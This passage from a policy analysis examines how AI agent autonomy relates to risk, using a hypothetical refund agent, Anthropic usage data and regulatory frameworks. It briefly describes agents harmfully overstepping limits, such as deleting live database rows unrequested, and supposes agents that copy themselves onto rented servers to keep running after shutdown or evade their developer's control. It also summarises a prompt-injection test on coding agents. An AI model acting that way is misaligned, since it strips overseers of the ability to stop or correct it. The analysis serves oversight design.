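Without them, any agent that runs code it has written would count as fully autonomous, including most coding agents of 2026. So would agents of this kind built with smolagents, a library from Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked. The *smolagents documentation* puts "code agents" at the top of a very similar scale.

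A coding agent's autonomy can depend on a user setting. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex normally works inside a boundary that limits which files it can change and whether its commands can use the network, and it asks for approval to go further. A user can instead choose "full access", which removes both the boundary and the approval requests. OpenAI doesn't allow this in its own use of Codex. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* permits only the sandboxed modes, and a network policy blocks unwanted destinations. Claude Code also lets users switch off its permission prompts.

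On the strictest reading, even an agent with full access is still constrained, for example by the privileges of the user's account and the supplier's power to cut off the model. That may be why Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation. Depending on the reading, then, the argument counts against nearly every coding agent, against a setting that many of them offer, or against no agent yet released.

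The middle reading is the most useful, but it changes the conclusion. Codex with a sandbox and Codex with full access are the same product, so the objection applies to offering or choosing the unrestricted setting rather than to developing a particular kind of agent.

It also weakens the premise about correction. Someone who gives Codex full access can still close the program, and even the top level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* keeps an emergency off switch. But the user loses the chance to refuse an action beforehand, and if the agent has already published a password, stopping it won't make the password secret again.

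An agent is harder to correct if it can keep itself running. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to restrict access to AI systems according to their risk, reserves its highest autonomy level for systems that can acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify their own deployment. An agent that had started copies of itself on rented servers could continue after its user switched off the original. The case that risk rises with autonomy is much stronger for such an agent than for one that only runs unreviewed code.

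### Risk and autonomy in real use

Anthropic's study of tool calls is a rare source of data on both quantities. Anthropic averaged Claude's scores, which run from 1 to 10, for groups of similar actions:

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated health checks of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
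| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A safeguard that began at an autonomy score of 7 would apply to the health checks but not to the patient records or the chemicals. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to which agents are dangerous. But the table can't show that autonomy and risk are unrelated or inversely related, because Anthropic picked these groups for their unusually high scores on one scale or the other. Across all groups, Anthropic found few that combined high autonomy with high risk.

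The scores are also only Claude's rough judgements, and some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades, and it suspects that many of the riskiest groups of actions, including the theft of keys, were security tests.

The risk score also reflects how bad the consequences could be if something went wrong, not how often things go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues' premise concerns a single activity as people give up control of it, whereas Anthropic compared different activities. Companies probably give agents the most freedom where mistakes do little harm. If so, risk and autonomy could look unrelated across all agents even if removing supervision made each one more dangerous. A shop that lets its agent send small refunds alone but holds large ones for approval would produce this pattern.

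A test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions comes closer to the right comparison. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks, ten times each, on coding agents running with and without an automated reviewer:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

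For each product, removing the check let more attacks through, but Codex with a reviewer was far more vulnerable than Claude Code without one. No person approved actions in either condition, so the test did not directly measure human oversight, and Codex's unreviewed mode also lacked a sandbox. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Even so, the results illustrate that less supervision can make a given agent riskier, but that the level of supervision is a bad way to rank different agents by risk.

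### When human control doesn't help

Developers of advanced models often treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a threshold for higher risk. Feng and colleagues object, using their example of two revenue-earning agents. Only the L5 agent passes such a test, because the L4 agent stops for approval. But if the L4 agent needs just one click to start earning, the two agents pose similar risks.

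Whether requiring a user's approval makes an agent safer depends on where the danger comes from. If a criminal is using the agent to run scams, approval offers no protection, because the criminal will give it. If the danger is that the agent will do something its user doesn't want, approval protects the user as long as the user understands the request and would refuse it. In an online shop, for example, an approval step could stop a confused agent from refunding the wrong customer, but not a dishonest employee from using the agent to pay a friend.

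Feng and colleagues add that intervention can make results worse, for example when users introduce errors because the information is too complex for them to understand. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that worked with people performed better than fully autonomous ones. Those studies measured task performance, not safety, but they suggest that intervention isn't normally harmful. Feng and colleagues also think that careful development of L5 agents may be justified in closed environments, where actions can't affect the outside world. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* makes no such exception.

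Data from Claude Code are more direct evidence against the premise that ceding control raises risk. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers missed most dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those where an automated classifier reviewed the actions.

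The figures are consistent with the experiment's finding that moving to higher autonomy need not raise risk if something better replaces the human check. They don't prove that handing approval to software made users safer, because they cover only flagged sessions and people who keep manual approval may do different work.

Two of the researchers who made the original argument have since examined this weakness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent does more of the work, its supervisor gets less practice, loses track of what is happening and tires of approving requests. If developers train a model on users' approvals, careless approval may also reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make further careless approval more likely.

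The paper still treats human oversight as critical, and the loss of skill is another reason to expect risk to grow with autonomy. But one of the paper's remedies is to let agents take some actions without asking, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. If that works, the refund agent could be safer with the $200 threshold than with an employee approving every payment. Risk would then fall as autonomy increased over part of the scale, before rising again.

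### Autonomy as a multiplier

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend autonomy as a warning sign by arguing that it makes other hazards worse without creating them. *MAIAM* takes this view, saying that autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". It separately assesses whether a system works in a field where mistakes are especially harmful, such as biological design or critical infrastructure.

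A simple model shows what a multiplier of this kind implies. Suppose an agent proposes *n* actions a year, a share *q* of them are wrong, reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, and each remaining error costs *L*. Then

expected loss = *n* × *q* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

If reviewers catch a share *c* of errors, removing them multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − *c*). If the refund agent proposes 60,000 payments a year, 3 percent are wrong and each error costs $38, the annual loss without review is $68,400. If employees catch 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the loss is about $59,100, and removing them multiplies it by only 1.16. If they catch 60 percent, the loss is about $27,400, and removing them multiplies it by 2.5.

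The cost of each error can matter much more. If every error cost $3,800, the agent would lose about $2.7 million a year even with the better employees, 40 times as much as the original agent running alone. An agent that can't do any damage has an expected loss of zero at every level of autonomy, and the automated health checks come close to this.

A scheme that scores autonomy and impact separately has to keep them distinct, which is difficult. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, but it reserves the highest impact score for agents that can, for example, write directly to a trading system with no human confirmation. Removing the confirmation would raise both scores, counting the same change twice. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for testing whether agents recognise risk, separates the factors more finely. Its six dimensions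 include how harmful the action is in itself, how many people or systems it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, sending the same stolen password to a thousand people instead of one changes the scale of the harm but not its intensity.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) argues that more autonomy changes the structure of risks as well as their size, because errors can build on one another inside the agent. The multiplier model leaves this out because it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a fraudster persuades the refund agent to save a note that a certain group of customers is entitled to double refunds. An employee who approved each payment would have many chances to notice, but an unsupervised agent could make hundreds of wrong payments because of that one note.

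Evidence for such effects is mostly qualitative. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, proposes the rule that "autonomy raises failure severity". When agents at low levels fail, they mainly waste time and give bad advice, while those at high levels make unsafe changes that are hard to undo. The survey states that the rule isn't an empirical measurement. Agents at the higher levels also have permission to change the network, so the rule partly describes the effect of permissions.

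### The relation a trigger needs

A precautionary trigger doesn't have to identify dangerous agents perfectly. Suppose an audit costs $1,000 and would prevent a $50,000 loss if the agent is dangerous. The audit is worth requiring if more than 2 percent of the agents it covers are dangerous, even though auditing the rest prevents no loss. A ban needs much stronger evidence because banning a safe agent gives up all of its benefits. The claim that autonomy tends to multiply harm may therefore justify an audit without justifying the conclusion that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

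An unnecessary audit of the health-check agent is a tolerable waste of money, but a trigger based only on high autonomy would also miss real dangers, such as the agent that retrieves patient records under close direction. A threshold low enough to include that agent would include nearly every other agent too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that autonomy's effect on safety depends on which actions the agent can take, how much harm its errors would do, and what can restrict or interrupt it.

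A trigger is therefore justified only if letting an agent take a specific class of actions without a person's consent raises the expected harm enough to warrant the safeguard, with the agent, its permissions and its surroundings unchanged. This can be true of payments that a shop can't recall even if it is false of health checks, so more autonomous agents don't have to be more dangerous in general, and risk doesn't have to rise at every step of an autonomy scale. The condition isn't met if reviewers catch almost nothing, or if a better check replaces them.

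Actions that call for precaution have to be identified by their potential harm, because the autonomy level can't identify them. There may be fairly few of these actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

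## Turning a level into required safeguards

Choosing safeguards requires assessing potential harm as well as autonomy. Two schemes from July 2026 do this in opposite orders. Under the Responsible AI Institute's ARC framework, an assessor rates an agent as it is, and the rating determines the agent's safeguards. At ExxonMobil, reviewers start from the most autonomy an agent could handle and reduce it until they can accept the risk.

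### The refund agent's score under ARC

The assessor selects one of Feng and colleagues' five levels and scores the agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. Liu and colleagues describe each score in only a few words, which leaves the assessor some discretion. These scores would be reasonable for the refund agent:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 to 3 | Depends on the approval setting |
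| Action authority | 2 or 3 | It sends money, which may count as "full transaction execution authority" |
| Decision scope | 1 | It decides one complaint at a time |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | One refund doesn't set off another |
| System reach | 2 | It uses the order records and the payment system |
| Blast radius | 1 | A wrong refund has a small effect |
| Persistence | 2 | It remembers earlier messages within a run |
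| Reversibility | 2 | The shop can ask for money back but may not get it |
| Control authority | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | It reads confidential customer records |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It doesn't combine data about different customers |
| Data egress paths | 1 | It can send out only replies and refunds |

The autonomy dimension gets a 1 if a person must approve every action, a 2 if the agent acts but a person can intervene, and a 3 if there is no oversight in real time. If payments are the actions that count, the four approval settings produce these tiers:

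| Approval setting | Level | Autonomy score | Average score if action authority is 2 | Tier if action authority is 2 | Tier if action authority is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each refund | L4 | 1 | 1.42 | Medium | High |
| An employee approves a batch each night | L4 | 1 | 1.42 | Medium | High |
| Only refunds above $200 need approval | L4 | 2 | 1.50 | Medium | High |
| An employee only reads the log | L5 | 3 | 1.58 | High | High |

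In the high tier, the shop would need outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and perhaps its board's approval before deployment. Unless the assessor gives action authority a 3, only the log-only setting leads to this tier. That setting's autonomy score of 3 is already enough, so selecting L5 would matter only if the assessor scored autonomy lower, for instance because an emergency off switch lets a person intervene.

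The average score can't affect the tier. Under the stated rules, an agent is low risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5, medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and high risk if any score is 3. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in the medium or high tier. With the $200 threshold, the refund agent's average reaches 1.5, but its tier stays the same.

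Levels 3 and 4 have little effect because they matter only in borderline cases. Under the rules, a case is borderline between low and medium only when the assessor is unsure whether to give a 1 or a 2.

In practice, then, the tier is the highest score, as in all seven of Liu and colleagues' example profiles. One profile, a system that only advises people, is in the high tier because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records. Another, an agent that makes purchases and payments at L3, is only in the medium tier. It scores 1 for action authority, the score for "read-only or advisory" agents, although it executes transactions. A score of 3 would move it to the high tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and if they can score a payment agent this way on their own scale, other assessors may well disagree about similar agents.

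They defend the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. The rule catches the closely directed agent that retrieves patient records, because its data sensitivity score puts it in the high tier. The drawback is that some precautions don't lower an agent's tier. The refund agent's payment tool puts it in the high tier whether or not an employee approves refunds, so the shop could save money by dropping the approval. An extra requirement within the high tier, such as an outside audit only for agents that make payments without approval, would remove that incentive.

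### How ExxonMobil lowers the allowed level

Zheng and colleagues rate capability from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. A C3 agent can complete a task that people have defined, while a C4 agent can plan and finish open-ended work from a goal. Allowed autonomy has its own five levels:

| Allowed level | People's part | What the agent may do | Example in the online shop |
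|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Do the work and call the agent when needed | Carry out one bounded task | Finds an order when an employee asks |
| A2, "instructions on" | Make the decisions and act on them | Recommend | Suggests a refund, which an employee pays |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Act with approval, or without it if someone can reverse the action or limit the harm | Pays once an employee agrees |
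| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits | Act without approval of each step, sometimes irreversibly | Pays alone within the manager's limits |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Run an operation under delegated authority | Runs the returns department |

The reviewers follow this procedure:

1. They rate the capability of the whole system, which sets the highest level they could allow. A C4 system can have at most A4.
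2. They ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible damage, how reversible the actions are, who is accountable and what protections exist.
3. If it isn't, they consider a lower level.
4. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the application before anyone deploys it.

ExxonMobil applied this to a system that finds and repairs gaps in a data platform, whose data includes live readings from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes each request to four specialised sub-agents. Each sub-agent is C3 by itself and usually reasons through only three or four steps. Given the instruction "find and fix data gaps", together they can locate a gap, work out its cause from the logs and start a repair job, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4.

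Zheng and colleagues did not allow A4, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power. They consider A3, where a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them, acceptable because people can check the repaired data against a reliable source, the chains of reasoning are short and the repairs are reversible. But people can reverse a hidden error only once somebody finds it, so the decision to allow A3 depends heavily on checking the data against that source.

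A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 but has permission only for A2. Its conclusions are hard to verify independently, and installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

The refund agent is probably C3, since each complaint is a defined task. The shop couldn't use the log-only setting, which would be A4 because nobody supervises individual payments. The $200 threshold could be A3 only if the shop could reverse small refunds or limit the damage from wrong ones. A3 therefore includes agents on both sides of the delegation boundary, and readers can't tell from the label alone whether a person consents to each payment.

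Unlike ARC's tiers, these levels take a company's precautions into account, so better protections can justify more autonomy. But the crucial judgment, whether the risk is acceptable, depends on ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires, and other companies would have to use their own. Even within one company, more than one level can be acceptable. Zheng and colleagues write that A2 would also have been viable for the data-repair system, and that the company could move between A2 and A3 as its confidence changed. The procedure is useful for internal decisions, but a regulator couldn't rely on two companies to give the same agent the same level.

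### Permission that expires

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table for security teams with one row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. Each row has an expiry date and records how autonomous the agent may be, who answers for its actions, where a person can approve or undo them, what risk remains, and what would reopen the decision.

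The autonomy levels, adapted from the SAE scale, are manual, advisory, supervised, conditional and independent. The step from supervised to conditional crosses the delegation boundary, and Zeltser, in a summary for the training organisation SANS, describes it as the biggest increase in authority. The team sets a separate level for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. For example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails might read every mailbox on its own but need approval to delete a message. If the agent instead quarantines messages so that staff can restore them, the team can let it handle routine removals alone.

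Zeltser suggests that the same columns would work for agents outside security, such as one that pays invoices. A row for the refund agent might allow it, until 1 June, to read orders independently and spend up to $200 at a time, with the shop's manager accountable.

The expiry date helps catch changes that nobody has noticed, which the other two schemes handle less well. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent after significant changes, but somebody has to notice the change. If an employee quietly raises the refund threshold to $10,000, the manager at least has a reason to check the settings when the permission expires. The manager could still renew it without checking, so the row also needs events that reopen the decision sooner. Zeltser's examples include a significant change of model and the wrongful removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter.

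More autonomy can also require approval from someone more senior. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) is an informal proposal from the head of the Cloud Security Alliance. It suggests that a business owner could authorise an agent that needs approval for each action, but an executive would have to accept the risk in writing for an agent with minimal supervision. Reviews would also become more frequent as autonomy increases, from yearly to weekly. Reavis leaves open how an auditor would verify that an agent operates at its claimed level.

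### Should anyone have to approve every action?

In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve everything an agent does, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It proposes asking whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary. Its evidence was that experienced programmers had shifted from approving actions to interrupting them, and its later experiment with dangerous commands strengthened the case.

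Anthropic sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often, but others share its concern. A security executive at Amazon says people who repeatedly review agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one and soon a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approving every action as impossible once agents take long sequences of steps, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Willison (2026), a software developer with an independent blog, agrees that constant approval doesn't work, but points out that Anthropic's automated check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent evidence.

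Anthropic also qualifies its claim, noting that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, whereas checking an agent's work in a field such as finance may take much more effort. When it made the automated check the default, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Monitoring isn't necessarily easier for people than approving. The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe also affects monitoring, since an employee who watches thousands of correct refunds gets little practice at recognising a wrong one.

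Anthropic's standard is also harder for a regulator to check. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate advanced AI, notes that it is typically easier to verify compliance with specific rules than with broad principles, although companies may follow rules mechanically or exploit loopholes. An inspector can test whether a payment waits for approval, but to decide whether an employee is "in a position" to intervene, the inspector has to consider how many agents the employee watches, what the screen shows and how much time there is to react.

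In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how an inspector might test an approval rule. They took public workflows built with the automation tool n8n and ran each one twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Of 59 comparable workflows, 55 stopped the action after the rejection and four carried it out anyway. All four had an approval step that a search of the source code would find, so an inspector who only looked for the step would have passed them.

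The language models were more reliable than the software around them. In online-retail tasks, such as cancelling orders, three models carried out none of 300 rejected actions, though they left seven of 300 approved ones unfinished. In a separate banking test, a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the reserve, but the software still made every approved transfer. An inspector should therefore also test whether an approval lapses when circumstances change.

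Regulators could make Anthropic's standard easier to check by measuring results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they can repair the damage. An inspector could adapt the shop's planted-claims test to count how many invalid refunds the employee stops before the money leaves. This takes more work than an approval test, and the inspector would have to choose a pass mark, but it measures protection more directly.

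Monitoring can't replace prior approval for a payment that becomes final within seconds, because the employee has no time to intervene. The shop would have to delay the payment or have a person or a better automated check review it first. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for *every* action, so its objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only a few named actions with serious and lasting effects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that approval requests stay meaningful when they are reserved for consequential actions, but it regards the right number of requests as an unsolved research question. A regulator could reasonably require approval for large, irrecoverable payments and a test of monitoring for the rest.

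### A ladder for the refund agent

The shop could combine these ideas in a ladder of its four approval settings. The figures below are illustrative:

| Approval setting | Safeguard added | Evidence needed first | Event that forces a move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each refund | A separate program holds the bank credentials and pays only approved refunds | A rejection stops the payment on every route to the bank account | A payment has no matching approval, so the agent may only recommend refunds |
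| An employee approves a batch each night | A cap on approvals per hour, and a monthly test with 50 planted invalid claims | Employees refuse at least 45 of 50 planted claims | Employees refuse fewer than 40 |
| Only refunds above $200 need approval | Limits on the total paid to each customer and per day, and a monthly recheck of 100 small refunds | A second employee rechecks 300 small refunds and finds none wrong | The monthly recheck finds four or more wrong |
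| An employee only reads the log | A 24-hour delay and a cancel button for refunds above $200, and a monthly outside audit | A second employee rechecks 1,000 large refunds and finds none wrong, and log readers cancel at least 45 of 50 planted ones in time | Log readers cancel fewer than 40 in a monthly test, or the audit doesn't take place |

Each new setting keeps the earlier safeguards that still apply. For example, once nobody approves payments, the payment program enforces the limits and the delay instead. The delegation boundary is between the nightly batch and the $200 threshold.

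The manager must sign off on every increase in the agent's level, but decreases happen automatically. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recommend this rule for each skill an agent learns. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer networks, similarly lowers an agent's level for one category of incident when its failure rate in that category passes a threshold. The shop could do the same for each type of complaint, such as damaged goods or late deliveries.

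A second employee does the rechecking because Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Their formula for promotion also requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier. Taken literally, this would prevent the promotion of an agent that had never needed correction, since its rate couldn't fall below zero. The ladder uses fixed limits to avoid this problem.

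If none of 300 randomly chosen refunds below the threshold is wrong, their true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent. The shop makes 60,000 refunds a year, 82 percent of them below the threshold, so that rate would mean about 490 wrong payments a year, or $18,700 if each cost $38. The shop can compare this sum with the cost of having an employee approve all the small refunds. Large refunds need a bigger sample because each mistake costs more. If none of 1,000 is wrong, the true rate is probably no higher than 0.3 percent, or about 32 mistakes a year. At $450 each, they would cost roughly $14,600.

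The limit of four errors allows for bad luck. If the true error rate is 1 percent, a recheck of 100 refunds will find four or more errors only about 2 percent of the time. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, a recheck will find that many about 74 percent of the time, so the shop would probably discover the problem within a month or two.

Every permission above the first setting expires after six months. A new model, a new tool or a higher threshold moves the agent down one setting until the shop has repeated the relevant checks. The shop needs to control when its model changes, because otherwise a supplier's update could suddenly move the agent down a setting.

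The shop also needs enough staff to handle a move down. If the agent drops from the $200 threshold to the nightly batch, about 135 more refunds a day will need approval, which is over two hours' work at a minute each. If no one has the time and practice to review them, employees will probably approve the refunds in a rush, and the move down will give little protection.

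## How existing rules treat autonomy

A shop that sets autonomy levels for its AI agent can drop them whenever it likes, because no law requires them. Driving law is unusual because it attaches duties to numbered levels. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and official guidance in Singapore and Britain all refer to autonomy or human oversight, but none ties duties to numbered autonomy levels. They mostly base duties on what people use the AI for, how much computing power went into training the model, or how much harm an action could do. A US military directive comes closest to an autonomy trigger, since it requires senior officials to review most weapons that can choose their own targets.

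### The EU AI Act

The first definition in the EU's 2024 AI Act describes an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions or recommendations. An explanatory recital describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The definition sets a minimum level of autonomy but does not rank systems above it. The refund agent meets this minimum under all four approval settings, because the model chooses the tool and the amount by itself, even when an employee must then approve the payment.

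The heaviest duties on an AI system depend mainly on its purpose. An annex lists high-risk uses, including hiring, judging people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Handling refunds isn't on the list, so the refund agent would not be high-risk even on the log-only setting. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every ranking.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". More autonomy can therefore require stronger oversight, but the Act doesn't specify which measures each level of autonomy requires. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it, but they don't normally have to approve each action.

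The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, although some police and border uses can be exempt. This consent requirement applies to one named action, however autonomous the rest of the system is.

How much a system leaves to a person can also take it out of the high-risk category. A system used for a listed purpose may be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles individuals can't use this exemption. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and documents its reasoning, which creates much the same incentive that carmakers had to declare Level 2. A provider might say that its software only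 prepares material for a recruiter's decision when in practice the software picks the winning applicant. Authorities can reclassify the system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its size, training data, number of users and benchmark results. The benchmark criterion includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability".

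In Annex XIII, autonomy is a capability of the model. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission could consider the model's ability to work alone, even if every product built on it asked permission before acting. Article 14, by contrast, concerns a system in use, so it matters whether that system must get approval before acting. The Act therefore uses "level of autonomy" for two things and defines a scale for neither. Annex XIII does set a numerical threshold for market reach, presuming a high impact on the EU market at 10,000 registered business users, but it sets none for autonomy.

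### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send state officials summaries of the risk from their internal use of the models. The shop has no duties under this law, whichever approval setting it chooses.

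Human oversight appears in the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
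- engage in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The absence of oversight therefore helps determine which harms a developer has to plan for, but it doesn't bring a developer under the law or move it to a stricter tier. Requiring it also narrows the second category, which includes a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent but may not include the same attack if a criminal directed the model at every step. This makes sense if legislators wanted the category to cover models that act on their own rather than as someone's tool, but the victims would suffer the same damage in both cases.

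SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful". If an agent broke into a power company's network while an operator approved hundreds of its commands without reading them, the developer could argue that this was meaningful supervision. The scenario is realistic, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Utah's draft law on clinical AI addresses this by listing the kinds of review that don't count, and California could do the same.

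### A weapon that selects its own targets

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. The 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by its crew is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

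Like the delegation boundary for AI agents, the boundary depends on whether a person chose the target, not on how much else the machine does. Both have a similar weakness, because the person's choice can be narrow or broad. "Specific target groups" could mean three identified vehicles or every vehicle of a certain type in a valley, just as an employee can approve a list of named payees or a plan to "refund affected customers".

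A weapon that crosses the boundary triggers two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive a review for urgent military need.

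The directive exempts four groups of weapons from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that engage only equipment;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
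- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

Except for the first, these exemptions depend on facts other than autonomy. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is highly autonomous, but it attacks objects, in defence, with an operator watching. The directive uses autonomy to decide which weapons to consider for review, then exempts those where the danger is lower or where a human couldn't react in time. A rule on AI agents could reasonably include a similar exemption for the health-check agents in Anthropic's data.

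A weapon with several settings doesn't qualify for the first exemption if any of them is autonomous, even if its crew normally selects every target. If a regulator treated the refund agent this way, the log-only option alone would bring it under the rule. This approach is reasonable for a few weapons programmes under one department's control, but it would also cover a great many commercial agents whose users never turn approval off.

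A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets undermine the original approval. California's list of changes that reopen a driverless permit has the same purpose. Neither rule requires the autonomy level to change.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, even for weapons that go through review. It also doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself, although such an agent is more like the shop's software than a missile is.

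The directive is also easier to apply than a rule for the general public, because the Defense Department is writing requirements for itself. The officials who review a weapon can demand its designs and test results and refuse to buy it.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026 and expanded it in May. Organisations can choose whether to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

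IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal). Autonomy depends on both the agent's instructions and human involvement. The shop could therefore lower the refund agent's autonomy by giving it a detailed procedure, even if nobody approved its payments.

The framework describes four unnumbered levels of human involvement, based on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent and the person work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as making a payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs none. Two of the shop's settings are both L4 on the original scale, but here approving each refund fits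 the second level best, while the $200 threshold fits the third.

No safeguard starts at any of these levels. Autonomy is instead one of several factors in a risk assessment, where IMDA treats it as affecting how *likely* an error is. The reversibility of the agent's actions and its access to sensitive data affect how *severe* the consequences would be. The framework then recommends human approval for particular kinds of action:

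- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval.

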